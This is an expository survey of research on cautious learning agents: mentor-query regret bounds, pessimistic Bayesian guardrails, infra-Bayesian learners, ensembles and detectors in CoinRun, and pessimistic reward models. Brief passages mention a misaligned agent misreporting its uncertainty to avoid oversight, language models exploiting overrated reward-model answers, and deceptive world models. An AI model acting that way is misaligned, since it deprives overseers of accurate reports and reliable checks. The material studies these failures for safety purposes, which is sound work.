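The first theorem compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so the agent isn't penalized for steering itself into situations the mentor would never have reached. Plaut and colleagues removed this restriction in a 2026 extension in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

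The extension covers Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, no resets and effects that may be permanent. Regret is now the total reward the mentor would collect in a separate run from the same starting state, minus the total the agent collects. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the agent's regret is T − 1.

Under the new form of local generalization, if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar state, its probability of landing in any given set of next states differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between the two states. As before, the agent doesn't see rewards and learns only from queries.

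The proof builds the agent in three stages, each of which converts a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

1. It starts with a standard learner that sees the mentor's action at every step. The new agent queries at random on k of the T steps on average and trains the learner only on the answers. This multiplies the limit on mistakes by at most T/k. If the standard learner makes at most 10 mistakes and the agent asks on one step in 20, it makes at most 200 on average.
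2. The familiarity check turns this agent into one that avoids catastrophe. Its total extra risk is at most L times the threshold times the number of mistakes.
3. The last stage leaves the algorithm unchanged. If an agent's total extra risk is at most R for every suitable payoff function, its regret in the Markov decision process is at most (T + 1) · R, provided the reward also satisfies local generalization.

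In the third stage, the proof uses the fact that a single run satisfies the catastrophe guarantee for all suitable payoff functions at once, so it can choose payoffs that track the probability of reaching any set of states. If R is 1 percent, the agent's chance of being in a given set of states is at most about 1 percentage point below the mentor's at every step. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent loses at most about 0.01 reward per step by being in worse states, or 10,000 over a million steps. It loses at most another 0.01 in total by choosing worse actions in the states it visits.

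The final theorem limits both the regret and the number of queries to order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring logarithms. Both therefore fall to zero relative to the length of the run, although the total regret can grow. The theorem doesn't need local generalization for the reward. Plaut and colleagues describe it as the first such guarantee for an infinite state space with irreversible effects. They also note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite environments where every mistake is recoverable. Irreversibility therefore need not make learning slower if the agent can ask a mentor.

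Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one can handle infinitely many states, but it learns to do only about as well as its mentor.

The smoothness condition is also harder to meet here, because it now applies to the environment. It limits how many different states can be the near-certain result of some action. If σ is 0.01, at most 100 states can follow an action with certainty. A server on which each command has one definite result would soon exceed that number. The alternative is to require finite Littlestone dimension, which rules out even a policy that switches at an unknown size threshold.

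### With nobody to ask

An agent may have to act before its mentor can answer, or have no mentor at all. Liaw and Plaut gave such an agent a safe fallback. In each round, it either *commits* to a policy it learned earlier or abstains. Abstaining gives a reward of exactly 0 and reveals nothing about the reward the agent would have received by committing. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative.

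The origin represents completely familiar situations, where committing is beneficial. The farther an input is from the origin, the more unfamiliar it is. The reward for committing is *Lipschitz*, meaning it differs between any two inputs by at most L times the distance between them. The inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

Suppose the chance that an input lies farther than r from the origin is 1/r. The average distance is then infinite, and for some reward functions, an agent that always commits in the first round has an infinite expected loss. Standard algorithms that begin by trying every action commit in the first round.

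In the opposite case, all inputs lie at distance T. Committing might always earn 1, or it might lose LT − 1 each time. An agent that never commits may miss out on T points, and if L is 1, an agent that commits even once may lose about T points. So no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss falls to zero.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains whenever an input is farther than about ln T from the origin, where T is the number of rounds in the run. It divides the trusted region within that radius into small cubes and commits in each one until its observations show, with a margin for error, that committing there is harmful. The trusted region doesn't expand during a run, even if committing turns out well near its edge. Longer runs have a larger trusted region, with a radius of about 13.8 for a million rounds and 20.7 for a billion.

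Regret, measured against the better choice in each round, is at most of order

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · (probability that an input lies outside the trusted region)

For any fixed distribution, this grows more slowly than T, but the second term can fall very slowly as a share of the run. If the chance of exceeding distance r is 1/r, the agent finds about 7 percent of inputs too unfamiliar over a million rounds and 5 percent over a billion. The share would fall to 1 percent after about 10⁴³ rounds.

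This agent learns by making mistakes, so it is safe only if mistakes near the origin are tolerable. The Lipschitz assumption guarantees this. With L = 1, a mistake on an input at distance 10 can lose at most 10 points, and a loss of a million points is possible only at a distance of at least a million. If a routine clean-up command on a familiar folder could destroy the archive, the assumption would fail and the agent might run the command.

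Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every run length T. A loss of a million points ruins a run of a million rounds but is negligible in a run of a trillion. For the owner of a destroyed archive, however, a longer run does not make up for the loss. The algorithm also has to know L and how noisy the rewards are, whereas the agent with a mentor needs to know neither.

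### Who decides what counts as similar

Plaut and colleagues stress that the agent with a mentor doesn't need to know which encoding of situations satisfies local generalization. Such an encoding has to exist, and the agent has to be able to tell how far the present situation is from the nearest relevant answer. In their X-ray example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable encoding would place the two far apart.

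This makes the assumption more flexible but leaves the difficulty to whoever builds the distance measure. The measure can place the two spots far apart only if its designers know, or a network has learned, that the danger jumps at 3 mm. Multiplying all distances by ten doesn't solve the problem, because L falls to a tenth but the number of situations the agent may have to ask about rises by a factor of up to 10ⁿ.

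Suppose one server command deletes an old folder and another, differing by a single character, deletes the only backup. The editor runs the first and would never run the second. If the encoding places them 0.00001 apart, L has to be at least 100,000, and the limits in the table for L = 1 no longer apply. The threshold in the million-round example is 0.0001, so once the editor has run the first command, the second looks familiar. Only the learned policy can then keep the agent from deleting the backup.

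A more cautious mentor would help. If the editor moved old folders to an archive instead of running either command, the same action would be right in both cases and local generalization would hold for the pair. The agent would then adopt the editor's caution, along with its drawbacks.

Near misses raise the same problem. Plaut suggests that agents could learn about catastrophes from close calls, such as a car coming within inches of a collision. But assumptions of this kind make it hard to represent two almost identical situations when one is harmless and the other irreparable, such as a deletion that failed only because a disk was locked and one that succeeded.

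In practice, the distance would probably come from software that detects unfamiliar inputs. The theorems require the software's distances to be exact, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector. Plaut leaves open whether standard detectors measure similarity suitably. He reports that in one video game, the more sophisticated detectors did no better than choosing at random when to ask.

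An agent might also have reasons not to ask. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty, and presents the approach as part of training a safe agent, not as a way to monitor one already deployed.

Even with a perfect distance measure, the agent needs enough answers to cover the situations it may face. If it can rely only on answers within a distance of about 0.1, ten answers cover a line of length 1, but a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 needs at least billions. The next table shows what the rate in the extension implies if all constants are 1 and logarithms are ignored. The same figures apply to the average regret per step.

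| Dimensions | Share of steps with a query in a run of a million | Length of run for that share to reach 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ steps |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² steps |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ steps |

These are upper limits, and an agent could do better if the situations it meets vary in only a few ways. For example, a folder's description might contain hundreds of numbers when only its age, its owner and the number of other copies matter. Liaw and Plaut mention this kind of simplicity as one way to improve their own rate, which also gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a record of the mentor's past decisions, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking. An editor's command history could serve this purpose, but it would contain few of the rare situations in which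 a wrong command is fatal.

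## Whether the bounds hold for hypothesis classes rich enough for real-world planning

The proofs about Bayesian agents allow very large hypothesis classes, but the bounds they give depend on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. A richer class usually leaves less weight for each member. If the prior halves with each extra bit of description, a true world model that takes K bits to describe has a weight of about 2^(−K).

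### What a longer description costs

A K of 1,000 bits is modest, equal to 125 characters of ordinary text. Christiano guessed that a detailed model of one human would need more than 100 trillion bits. The table shows what the bounds imply if designers accept a 1 percent chance that the protection fails. The row for β assumes a harmful event that takes 20 bits to describe, and the last row assumes two actions and a mentor model of K bits.

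| | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight of the true model | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 9 × 10⁻³⁰² |
| α must be below | 8 × 10⁻³³ | 9 × 10⁻³⁰⁴ |
| Most models the α rule can keep | about 10³² | about 10³⁰³ |
| 1 − β must be at most | 8 × 10⁻³⁹ | 9 × 10⁻³¹⁰ |
| Steps before the imitator's query bound is informative | about 10¹²⁸ | about 10¹²¹² |

A computer can store the tiny thresholds as logarithms, so they are not a problem in themselves. A more serious problem is that the plausible set can contain as many as 1/α models. It may be much smaller in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

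The other bounds weaken at different rates. Enumeration may need almost 2^K queries. With 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely hypotheses and the other settings used earlier, the regret bound for Kosoy's agent is informative only for horizons above 10¹⁸⁰ steps.

The agent with the golden handcuffs does much better on this count because its bound on safety deferrals depends on the logarithm of the true model's weight. A longer description of the world therefore raises the bound only in proportion to K. For a 20-bit event and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 7 billion deferrals at K = 100 and 70 billion at K = 1,000, ignoring the constant in the condition on L. But protecting against a 20-bit event requires an L of about a million, and the performance bound is then uninformative for the first 10³⁸ steps. Protecting against harms with long descriptions thus still weakens the performance bound.

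### False alarms at every step

The copies of the true world that protect the pessimistic agent from harmful events also exist for harmless events, and they can have an extreme effect on the number of queries.

Suppose the agent on the server can delete, compress or leave a folder at each step. For any step n, the class contains three copies of the true world. In one, reward ends if the agent deletes the folder at step n, in another if it compresses it, and in the third if it leaves it alone. If all three are in the plausible set when step n arrives, every policy has a worst-case reward of zero and the agent asks the mentor.

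These copies are simple, because a program can specify n in roughly log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits and the action in two more. Suppose K = 100 and the designers choose β from the table to guard against 20-bit events. Once the true model holds half of the posterior weight, the plausible set includes every copy whose event takes up to about 125 bits. That covers all three copies for every step up to about 10³³, so the agent asks the mentor at every one of those steps. At a thousand steps per second, they would take 4 × 10²² years.

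This is consistent with the theorem that queries become rare. Posterior weights add up to 1, so fewer than 1/(1 − β) models can each have a weight above 1 − β. As n grows, describing step n takes more bits, and eventually the copies for most steps have too little weight to trigger a query. After that, the agent asks for this reason only at steps with unusually short descriptions, such as step 2²⁰⁰, and the total number of these queries is finite.

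The same limit applies to protection, because the β rule guarantees nothing about models with weights below 1 − β, though it may include some of them. The safety theorem therefore does not cover a harm that takes too many bits to describe, just as it does not cover a harmless event with an equally long description.

Removing models that mention the step number would not help much. The real server has scripts that run on certain dates, and other changing quantities, such as the number of files ever created, can serve as a clock. A guardrail with a very small α has the same difficulty, but it rejects the actions instead of asking about them.

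One short description can cover many harms. "A command removes the last copy of a file" is a single event that covers every file and every command. A copy of the world for this event protects all the files until the first loss. But a description can be too broad. "Something happens that has never happened before" is even shorter, but it comes true almost immediately, and the copy for it loses all its weight. The theorem is most useful for a broad kind of disaster that has a short description, has never happened and is never part of the mentor's normal work.

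### How quickly data can separate the models

Optimists reply that the prior weight matters only at the start. Cohen and Hutter consider the dependence on the true model's weight "less of a bother than it appears", because letting the mentor act alone at first can raise that weight.

How long the true model takes to gain weight depends on how soon its rivals disagree with it, as Cohen and colleagues point out. If each answer eliminates half of the rivals' weight, the true model's weight rises from 2^(−K) to about one half in K answers. If the rivals drop out one at a time, this can take on the order of 2^K steps.

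Real data rarely eliminate exactly half of the rival models, but they can still separate the models quickly. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent observations, a rival's log posterior falls relative to the true model's at an average rate equal to the KL divergence from the truth to the rival. Suppose a typical rival predicts only slightly worse than the truth and loses 0.01 nats per observation. If the true model starts 1,000 bits behind, it catches up after about 69,000 observations, or 19 hours at one observation per second. A server produces many observations per second, and most wrong models of it would probably mispredict ordinary events all the time.

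If the initial period raises the true model's weight from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to one half, designers can raise 1 − β from 8 × 10⁻³⁹ to about 5 × 10⁻⁹ and still guard against 20-bit events. The copies that predict disaster at a given step then cover about the first 95,000 steps instead of the first 10³³. If the mentor acts alone for longer than that, most of the predicted steps will have passed before the agent takes over, although other copies could count from a later event, such as the most recent restart.

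The sceptics point to models that agree with the truth about everything the mentor does, so no amount of data about the mentor's routine can refute them. These models include the copies that the harm bound needs, deceptive models, and models that wrongly predict harm from useful things the mentor has never tried.

Suppose a model wrongly gives each folder deletion a 0.1 percent chance of disaster. Every harmless deletion lowers the model's weight by 0.1 percent relative to the true model's, so 69,000 deletions lower it by a factor of about 2^100. The false alarm therefore disappears if the mentor deletes folders every day, but remains forever if the mentor never deletes anything.

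Each side is therefore right about part of the problem. An initial period can largely offset the complexity of the world, often in a time proportional to K, but not the complexity of the harm. For a 100-bit event, even with half the weight on the truth, the step alarms cover about 4 × 10²⁷ steps, and each extra bit roughly doubles that number. Designers have to decide how complicated a harm to guard against, and no setting covers complicated harms without also covering simple novelties.

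### An agent smaller than its world

All of this assumes that the class contains the true model. Cohen and Hutter consider this assumption innocuous for a class that covers roughly every world a program could simulate, but no computer can calculate exact posterior weights for that class. Keeping only models that the agent can run makes the calculation possible in principle, but the class then almost certainly excludes the real world. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that any family of models that includes an exact description of physical law would be intractably large, if only because the physical world is far more computationally complex than the agent.

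The agent is also part of its world. Its program uses the server's memory and disks, so an exact model of the server would have to contain the agent, including the agent's model of the server. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls this obstacle *irreflexivity*, meaning that an agent can't specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself.

A commenter on Gelb's post questioned whether learning requires a simulation. Suppose a hidden function takes a network of points and lines and returns a number. The number is either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other (the first hypothesis) or the size of the largest group with no connections between them (the second). Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but a learner that can choose the input can submit a network in which every point is connected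 to every other. If the network has n points, the function returns n under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so the learner can identify the correct hypothesis with one query.

The reply was that this is true but rarely matters outside contrived examples. Designers use a learning algorithm because they don't know most of what the agent has to find out, so the class must be broad and mostly uninformative. They are very unlikely to be able to write down such a class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. This seems right for the physical world, although the example shows that a hypothesis can be easy to identify without being easy to run.

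Realizability can also fail because of the mentor. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each try to learn the other's strategy, assuming that it belongs to a known class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to the class, so if both players learn such strategies, each can face a strategy they had ruled out. A mentor whose habits change in response to the agent, while the agent is learning them, puts the agent in a similar position. Finding a natural class that contains its own learner is called the *grain of truth problem*, and it is still open.

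### When the best predictor is wrong about harm

Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent observations, the posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, even if no model in the class is true. These models best predict the data as a whole, which can be an advantage or a drawback.

Gelb gives examples of both with a learner that assumes it is watching a coin of unknown bias. If the results strictly alternate between heads and tails, the learner's estimate approaches one half, which is the right frequency, though it misses the pattern. If the results come as one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the learner ends each block favoring the side that just came up, and the next block is the other side. After the first 15 results, it gives tails a probability of 11/17, or 65 percent, and 16 heads follow. Each block is twice as long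 as the last, so the learner stays wrong for longer each time.

Rare harm creates a different problem, because errors in predicting it have little effect on a model's overall accuracy. Suppose a clean-up command on the server finishes within a minute 70 percent of the time and, independently, destroys a file once in 1,000 uses. The hypothesis class contains two models with equal prior weight.

| | Finishes within a minute | Destroys a file |
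|---|---|---|
| Truth | 70% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Model A | 70% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Model B | 60% | 1 in 1,000 |

Model A's error about the danger adds about 0.0014 nats to its loss per use, compared with about 0.0216 nats for Model B's error about the time. The evidence favours A by about 0.02 nats per use, so after 1,000 uses A is typically several hundred million times as likely as B. When the command destroys a file, B's weight rises tenfold relative to A's, but about 100 ordinary uses reverse that increase.

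A guardrail that rejects risks above 1 in 2,000 would reject the command as long as B was in the plausible set. With α = 10⁻⁶, B typically drops out after about 700 uses by the editor. With the much smaller values of α from the table, it drops out after about 3,700 uses for K = 100 and about 35,000 for K = 1,000. Once B is out, the guardrail allows the command, and the agent destroys about ten files in every 10,000 uses instead of the one that A predicts. If the class contains the true model, a small enough α keeps that model in the plausible set forever with high probability, but otherwise a smaller α only delays the failure, by an amount proportional to the logarithm of 1/α.

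A third model with A's timing and B's danger would solve this case. But if a model has to get 20 separate features of the server right, and each has two candidate descriptions, covering every combination takes about a million models. A richer class reduces the risk that the best predictor is wrong about harm, but it also lowers the prior weight of the model that is right about everything.

It would help if an approximately correct model were good enough. Some regret bounds in reinforcement learning allow for model error by adding a term proportional to the error times the number of steps. Appel and Kosoy object that such bounds typically require the approximation to be good everywhere, while realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that their imitator will rarely cause certain bad events if the best approximation of the mentor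 rarely causes them, but they have not proved it.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Another response is to use hypotheses that explain only part of the world. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only such partial explanations, much as people reason cautiously about what could go wrong without a complete theory of the world. They list this as an open problem.

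Infra-Bayesianism, which began with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* in 2020, is the most developed attempt at a theory of this kind. A hypothesis can be a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution. The set leaves open whatever the hypothesis doesn't specify, and the agent values each option by its worst case over the set. The pessimistic agent also uses worst cases, but it takes them over complete models of the world, one of which has to be true. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is true if the world always stays within the limits it sets.

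Gelb illustrates the difference with a betting game. The game has two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50 percent chance that the answer is yes, and a powerful predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. The player can decline or bet, winning $1.10 for a right answer and losing $1 for a wrong one. A Bayesian player who assumes that Omega's choice has nothing to do with the player's answers expects to gain 5 cents and bets. But Omega can choose a question the player will get wrong unless the player's answers to both are right, which happens only a quarter of the time, so the player loses 47.5 cents on average.

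The infra-Bayesian player keeps the 50 percent probabilities but considers every way Omega might choose. In the worst case, any bet loses money on average, so the player declines. The player doesn't need an accurate model of Omega, which it couldn't have if Omega were more complex than the player.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, applied the idea to bandit problems. Each hypothesis assigns each arm a credal set over outcomes, and an adversary picks from that set in every round. For example, a hypothesis might fix the average total time of a backup but not how that time splits between disk and network. Regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best average reward it could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis. Someone with a complete model of the adversary might get more reward, but regret isn't measured against that.

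Appel and Kosoy generalized this to other problems, including episodic reinforcement learning. For linear bandits of this kind, they proved that regret grows roughly as √T over T rounds, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak then found an efficient algorithm for the special case where linear equations relate the chosen arm to the average outcome, and the arms and outcomes each fill a ball.

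Their simpler algorithm, whose regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), works in blocks of n rounds.

1. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents what it has learned about the equations.
2. If the ellipsoid allows no outcome at all for some arm, the learner chooses such an arm to find out more. Otherwise it chooses the arm with the best worst case among the outcomes that the ellipsoid allows.
3. It plays that arm for the whole block and averages the outcomes.
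4. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

The number of enlargements grows only logarithmically with n. Each block with an enlargement adds at most about n to the regret, and every other block adds about √n. The faster version, which Kosoy and Pathak credit to the AI model GPT-6 Astra, ends a block as soon as the outcomes are surprising enough. This reduces the regret to roughly √T, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

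The bound depends on the number of dimensions instead of a prior weight, so it avoids the factor of 2^K even though the class contains infinitely many hypotheses. But the learner starts by trying the arms it knows nothing about, which on the server would mean running the fatal command. The regret bound allows this because each round offers the same choices, whatever happened before. The result therefore addresses misspecification but does not yet cover irreversible harm.

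In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. In their main test of caution, one arm gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the arm that gives the point more often also sometimes loses the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm gives the point more often, but takes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

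| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with the right prior | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with the right prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does exactly as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. It does worse when most worlds are safe. Its regret of 39.6 is equivalent to choosing the worse arm 99 times, since the better arm earns an average of 0.4 points more per round. Without a mentor to ask, the agent has no safe way to discover that the better arm is harmless.

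The experiment has two arms, no changing state and a hypothesis class that includes both kinds of world, so it tests the effect of a wrong prior but not of a class that omits the true world. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that larger hypothesis classes and continuous states remain open problems, and that their agent's regret still grows linearly. A sceptical review, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, calls the general guarantees for such agents "pretty weak", though it says the theory may be a step towards better ones.

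### What it costs to find the most alarming theory

Even with a suitable class, the agent has to find the plausible models. Cohen and Hutter describe a procedure that goes through the models in order of prior weight, calculates how well each one fits the history, and stops when the unchecked models can no longer affect the result.

A longer history makes this much harder. Suppose the best short model gives each of 1,000 observations a probability of one half. A 1,000-bit program that contains the whole record would give that record a probability of 1, which would make up for the program's low prior weight. The procedure can't stop until it has dealt with such programs, and there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of that length. Planning over all possible futures adds further computation. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate, and hope that better general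 methods for Bayesian reasoning will also help here.

A guardrail needs only the plausible theory that predicts the most harm from the proposed action, but it must find that theory again for each new action. Bengio and colleagues suggest *amortized inference*, which trains a neural network in advance to produce likely theories quickly. But the theory that predicts the most harm may have very little weight. A guardrail that draws 1,000 theories at random from the posterior has a 37 percent chance of missing one with a weight of 0.001. To find a theory with a weight near the α for K = 100, it would need about 10³² draws on average.

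A directed search could do far better, because a theory is much easier to check than to find. Once the search finds an alarming theory, the guardrail can calculate how well it fits the data and compare that fit with the best known theory's. But a failed search doesn't prove that no such theory exists. Missing the most alarming theory always makes the guardrail less cautious, because it then underestimates the highest plausible risk.

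Kosoy and Pathak's results suggest that no general shortcut exists for worst-case planning. Their efficient algorithm stops working after small changes to the problem. Finding the arm with the best worst case is NP-hard if the outcomes fill a simplex (the shape formed by all ways of dividing a whole into parts) instead of a ball, or if the arms fill a general polytope (a shape with flat sides). This is true even for a planner that already knows the true hypothesis. NP-hardness means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, but many practical cases may still be easy. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem in which planning is easy but learning is still hard, so a fast planner would not be enough.

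## Approximations in trained neural networks

Designers who cannot compute exact posterior weights have to approximate the plausible set with trained neural networks. Researchers have tried four approximations, and each keeps a different part of the theory.

| Substitute | When the agent asks | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of networks | The networks disagree | Several hypotheses that fit the data | Any assurance that one of them is right |
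| One network's output probabilities | The highest probability is low | A graded measure of doubt | The difference between ignorance and chance |
| Detector of unfamiliar input | The input looks unlike the training data | The familiarity check | Exact distances, and the comparison with past cases of the same action |
| Network that estimates a posterior | The estimated risk is high | Weights that follow the evidence | The highest plausible risk, and a known limit on the error |

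### Networks that share a mistake

An ensemble of networks is the closest approximation to a set of plausible world models. Designers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, treat each as a hypothesis, and have the agent ask the mentor when the networks disagree. The agent can also plan for the worst case among them. In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), an early example, the agent draws N reward models and looks for a policy that does well on the k models least favorable to that policy. The tests used images of handwritten digits and gave the agent the option of asking for help.

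Under realizability, Bayes' rule probably keeps the true model in the plausible set. Training neural networks doesn't ensure this, because each run returns a single solution, and similar runs can return similar solutions. For example, if ten networks each miss a certain danger in 5 percent of cases and their errors are independent, all ten miss it about once in 10 trillion cases. But if the errors come from a gap in their shared training data, all ten miss it in the same 5 percent of cases, and the ensemble is no safer than one network.

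Such errors can lead a planner to choose bad plans that the model predicts will work. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) studies planners that search for actions which, according to a learned world model, will reach a goal. On 148 problems involving a wall with a door, one planner's final plans succeeded 39 percent of the time. The rate of "adversarial" plans, which work in the model but fail in reality, was 52 percent. Retraining the model on corrected position labels cut that rate to 5 percent or less. Faulty labels therefore caused much of the problem, and an ensemble trained on the same labels would probably have agreed on many of the same impossible plans. Checking the model's predicted states for consistency cut the rate to 10 percent without new labels.

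Another approach trains one network to be pessimistic, much like the adversary that Cohen proposed for approximating the pessimistic agent. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The language model may then learn to give answers that the reward model overrates. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues repeat two steps.

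1. A base language model writes several answers, and the current reward model selects the one it scores highest.
2. The training adjusts the reward model to reduce

(average score of selected answers − average score of reference answers) + b · (error in predicting people's choices)

The first part lowers the scores of answers that the reward model may overrate. The second part keeps the model consistent with the data, and a larger b means less pessimism. On a summarization task, answers selected by the pessimistic model beat human-written summaries 39.2 percent of the time, compared with 32.0 percent for those selected by an ordinary reward model.

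Xu and colleagues also prove, under standard assumptions, that this selection does about as well as selection with any other reward model, provided the dataset covers the answers that the other model would select. The result resembles the pessimistic agent's guarantee of matching its mentor, but with a dataset in the mentor's place, so the language model can't defer to a mentor on answers that the data don't cover.

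### The coin and the wall

Experiments with CoinRun, a simple video game, test whether a trained agent notices what it doesn't know. The agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far right, and by the end the agent collects it in about 95 percent of levels. When researchers move the coin elsewhere, the agent ignores it and heads for the right-hand wall. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

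In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave such an agent a mentor, a second network trained on levels with moved coins. When the agent asked for help, the mentor chose an action, and control then returned to the agent. Getting the coin earned 10 points, and any other outcome earned 0. The researchers ran each asking rule on 1,000 levels at many thresholds to compare the rules at the same asking rate (the share of steps on which the agent asked).

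Five of the rules used the agent's action probabilities. One asked for help whenever the highest probability fell below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers recorded these probabilities on the training levels and took a percentile. With the 20th percentile, the agent asked for help about 20 percent of the time. All five rules beat an agent with no help, and none was significantly better than the others.

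The experiments also included Deep SVDD, a detector that learns what ordinary inputs look like and scores how far a new one departs from them. The detector worked better on the agent's internal representation of the screen than on the raw image. But asking for help at random on a fixed share of steps clearly outperformed all five probability rules and did about as well as the detector.

With the probability rules, the agent mostly asked the mentor for help at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. It rarely asked when it reached the coin, the only thing that had changed. When the agent asked at random, it did so throughout the level, so the mentor could often steer it before it made the mistake.

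Trinh and colleagues trained two asking rules directly on the test levels to find out how much better a rule could be. Designers of a real system usually couldn't do this. Both rules did far better than every other method. With the first, which used the screen image, the agent asked 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the second, which used only the agent's internal representation, the agent asked 6.1 percent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 percent without it. It tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. The researchers concluded that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, no rule that relies on this state can detect that the coin has moved.

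### Why the ensemble did no better than chance

Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026) changed the design so that once the agent asks, the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level. Plaut, a co-author, describes the results in his research agenda. The baseline agent asks with probability p at the start of each level, so its average return rises linearly with p from the agent's own return to the mentor's.

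Average returns range from roughly 8.2 to 9.6. If the agent alone earned 8.2 and the mentor 9.6, asking at the start of half the levels would earn 8.9. A better rule would have to earn more than 8.9 at the same asking rate.

Two simple rules worked best. Under one rule, the agent asked for help when its highest action probability was low, and under the other, it asked with a fixed probability q at every step. The ensemble and Deep SVDD did not beat the baseline.

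The fixed-probability rule works because an agent that has missed the coin keeps playing. With q = 0.01, an agent that reaches the coin in 50 steps has a 39 percent chance of asking for help first, while one still playing after 500 steps has a 99 percent chance of having asked. Most of the help therefore goes to levels where something has gone wrong, even though the chance of asking at each step doesn't depend on what is on the screen.

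The change in design probably also explains why the rule based on the highest probability did better than before. Even when the agent asks for help late, at the wall, a mentor who stays in control can go back for the coin.

Plaut suggests that the ensemble and the detector failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than such methods usually have to detect. The earlier finding about the agent's internal state suggests a further explanation. "Get the coin" and "reach the wall" fit every training level equally well, so a Bayesian agent would keep both hypotheses unless its prior strongly favored one, and it could ask the mentor as soon as the two recommended different actions. If every network in the ensemble has learned to reach the wall, however, their outputs will not disagree when the agent runs past the coin.

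Adding networks to the ensemble would help only if some of them learned the right goal. If one training run in 50 produced such a network, an ensemble of five would include at least one about 10 percent of the time, and an ensemble of 100 about 87 percent. If no run produced one, the size of the ensemble would make no difference. In the exploding-bandit game, by contrast, the researchers could list every hypothesis and compute its weight.

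The success of the fixed-probability rule is little evidence that it is safe, because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. On the server, an agent that asked for help only after working on a task for a while might already have deleted the backup. Plaut proposes a version of the game in which the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) compares seven detectors for predicting when a robot will fail. On a sorting task, their accuracy ranged from 0.48 to 0.67. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing would score 0.5. One detector detected 93 percent of failures but also raised an alarm in 80 percent of successful runs, which would soon tire a human mentor. Another raised few false alarms but detected only 9 percent of failures.

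### What a language model's probabilities reveal

A single network's probabilities mix two kinds of uncertainty. If a network gives a deletion a probability of 0.5, the editor may delete half of all such folders, or the network may not have learned what this editor does. The conservative imitator defers only in the second case, but a rule based on one network's highest probability does not distinguish the two cases.

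The probabilities may still be useful if they are lower when the model is wrong. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and used the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right 80 percent of the time when its confidence is 80 percent.

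According to Plaut's summary of the evidence, base models are well calibrated, and earlier work found that their calibration improves with capability. Models trained further for chat are poorly calibrated, and their calibration does not improve with capability. But in both groups, more confident answers are more likely to be correct, and this relationship is stronger in more capable models.

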